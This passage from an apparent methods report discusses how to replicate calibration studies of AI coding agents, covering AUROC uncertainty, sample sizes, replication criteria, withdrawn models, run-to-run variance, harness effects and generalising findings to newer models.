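Before the work, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.62, with 35 successes and 65 failures. A standard approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of A, with s successes and f failures, is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (s − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (f − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (s × f)

where Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). For this result, Q₁ is 0.449 and Q₂ is 0.475, so

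SE² = (0.236 + 34 × 0.065 + 64 × 0.090) ÷ 2,275 = 0.0036

The standard error is 0.06, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.74. Kaddour and colleagues got almost the same interval, 0.50 to 0.75, by resampling their tasks.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks:

| Tasks | Successes | Failures | 95% margin around an AUROC of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 65 | ± 0.12 |
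| 400 | 140 | 260 | ± 0.06 |
| 560 | 196 | 364 | ± 0.05 |
| 3,500 | 3,395 | 105 | ± 0.05 |

The last row is for an agent that succeeds 97% of the time, close to what the best agents of late 2026 achieve on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Such an agent fails so rarely that reaching the same precision takes about six times as many tasks.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If all 560 tasks came from the 11 public repositories in SWE-bench Pro, and results within a repository had a correlation of 0.1, the interval for the success rate would be about 2.4 times as wide. A replication therefore needs more repositories as well as more tasks.

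### Significance is a poor test of replication

A repeat study can fail to reach statistical significance without contradicting the original result, although people often call this a failed replication. Suppose one study of 400 tasks finds an AUROC of 0.62, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.68, and a second study of 100 tasks finds 0.58, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.70. Only the first is significantly better than guessing. But the difference between them is 0.04, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.17, so there is no evidence that the true AUROCs differ.

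This would happen often. If the true AUROC were exactly 0.62, a study with 35 successes and 65 failures would produce a significant result only about half the time, and two such studies would both produce one only about a quarter of the time.

Two significant results can also disagree. With 560 tasks each, AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.75 would both be clearly better than guessing, but the difference of 0.15 would have an interval of about 0.08 to 0.22, which excludes zero. The National Academies call it "restrictive and unreliable" to accept a replication only when both results are significant, and recommend comparing the results themselves.

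### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

Before a team sees any outcomes, it should write down its criterion for replication, starting with how large a difference in AUROC would matter. Suppose the team reads the 50 of GPT's 100 patches with the lowest confidence. If the confidence reports for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the team would find about 36 of the 65 failures at an AUROC of 0.62 and about 40 at 0.72. It might decide that any smaller difference is unimportant and set its margin at 0.10.

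It can then apply three rules to the 95% interval for the difference between the two AUROCs:

- If the whole interval is between −0.10 and 0.10, the result has replicated.
- If the whole interval is outside that range, the replication has failed.
- In any other case, the evidence is inconclusive.

Without the third rule, a small and noisy repeat could pass for either a success or a failure.

By these rules, no replication, however large, could confirm GPT's AUROC of 0.62. The original study's standard error alone gives the difference between the two AUROCs a margin of about 0.12, so the interval could never fit within 0.10 on either side of zero. The replication could fail only if the new AUROC was below about 0.40 or above about 0.84. It would be better to treat the original result as a rough guide and run two larger studies, or to test a claim that doesn't depend on the exact original figure.

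Overconfidence is much easier to test this way. The criterion could require the 95% interval for the overconfidence gap to lie entirely above 10 points. For GPT's reviews of its finished patches, the published gap of 39 points and Brier score of 0.40 imply an interval of about 29 to 49 points. If the true gap were 39 points, a repeat with only 25 tasks would meet the criterion about 80% of the time.

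For confidence during the work, the team could measure the change between two fixed points in each run and average it across runs. It might treat an average change of less than 5 points as no change, and a clear change in the opposite direction from the original result as a failed replication.

The team should also fix the other choices in advance, including the exact prompt, when to ask for confidence, how to treat crashed runs and which measure is the main one. A team that tries to replicate the SWE-bench Pro study's highest AUROC, 0.68, should expect a lower number, because the best of many noisy estimates is usually partly luck. Fixing thresholds in advance is practical, since Cao did it in the audit of early predictions and He and colleagues did it in their study of file-finding.

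### When the original experiment no longer exists

#### Withdrawn and updated models

Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI models and came with code and data that looked usable. Only five of these could be run. Two reproduced in part, and three did not reproduce.

In one of the failures, the original paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. Fifteen new runs gave a 95% range of about 46% to 55%. The paper didn't name the exact version of GPT-4, so the difference may or may not be due to a change of model.

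Withdrawn models affected five of the 18 papers, but most of the obstacles were more ordinary, such as missing files and unspecified software versions. Angermeir and colleagues studied only two conferences and OpenAI models, and didn't ask the original authors for help, so their results may not represent the whole field.

One of the partial successes shows why a margin matters. For one set-up in a study of vulnerability detection, precision ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 identical runs. The published value of 75.2% fell within the expected range, but many quite different values would have too.

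*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025; revised June 2026) requires studies to report the exact model version, its settings, the date of the study and the prompts. It recommends repeating runs, giving a reason for the number chosen, and recording what the agent did. For OpenAI's models, a code called a system fingerprint can show that something has changed, but it can't restore the old version.

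The guidelines also recommend including an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. If a later rerun of a calibration study gave the same scores for the open model but different ones for the commercial model, a change in the commercial model would be a more likely cause than a change in the tasks or the grading program. But the open model may be weaker than the agents developers use, and its calibration may not resemble theirs.

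#### Different outcomes from the same agent

An unchanged model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two runs by Qwen3-32B on a Django task, with the model set to choose its most likely token every time. The first 93 tokens were identical. The run that then searched for a class in a particular file failed the task, while the run that searched the whole directory succeeded.

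Some agents often pass a task on one run and fail it on another. In the same study, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 53% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 16% in all five. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar result for GLM-5.1, which had both passes and failures over five runs on 16 of 32 test scenarios.

A rerun can produce a different overconfidence gap even if every forecast is the same, because the agent's success rate varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports a typical standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which implies about 3.4 points on 100. Two runs of an identical agent on the same 100 tasks could then differ by as much as 9 points by chance. Running each task several times in both studies would reduce this variation.

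#### Changed harnesses and remembered tasks

Changing the harness can affect a calibration result far more than random variation between runs. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 34.9% with another. If it had reported 70% confidence on every task, its overconfidence gap would have been 6.5 points with the first harness and about 35 with the second. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) shows, across 143,209 runs, that even agents with nearly the same results can work in consistently different ways, which could change the forecasts they make during a task.

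A newer model may also have seen the benchmark's official fixes in training. If so, it would solve more tasks, and its overconfidence gap would shrink even if it was no better at judging its own work. New tasks avoid this problem, but they make the repeat an extension, and any difference in results could come from the tasks.

### Whether a new model can replicate an old result

Suppose a team repeats the SWE-bench Pro study with GPT-6 Astra and finds that it is well calibrated. One view is that this result can't contradict the original finding that GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident in February 2026, because it measures a different model. On this view, only another run of GPT-5.2-Codex could replicate the original result.

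The other view is that few people care about GPT-5.2-Codex for its own sake. Kaddour and colleagues present their finding as a general pattern of "agentic overconfidence", so it should hold for models outside the original sample. Angermeir and colleagues accept that models change quickly, but argue that general insights should last longer than a year, and that research is hard to build on when its findings don't last that long.

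Testing a new model can't replicate a calibration figure measured on an older one, but it can test a general claim about coding agents. For example, Claude Opus 5 usually scored its rebuilt programs too low. This doesn't affect any earlier result for Opus 4.5, but it counts against the claim that all agents overrate their work.

Researchers often don't make clear how general their claims are. The National Academies recommend that they discuss which features of a study others could change without affecting the result. In a calibration paper, they could state that they expect overconfidence in any model that solves fewer than half of the tasks. A later team would then know whether a result for GPT-6 Astra tests that claim.

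The best design tests both an old model and a new one on the same tasks with the same harness. The old model's results show whether the original finding replicates, and the comparison shows what has changed with the new model. If the old model's developer has withdrawn it, researchers can test only the general claim.

A series of calibration measurements would be more useful than a judgment about whether one study replicated another. The National Academies note that replication can be a matter of degree and that reviews of accumulated evidence are often more informative than single repeats. For coding agents, such a review could list each model's overconfidence gap, AUROC and success rate in order of release, so that readers could distinguish better self-judgment from a higher success rate.
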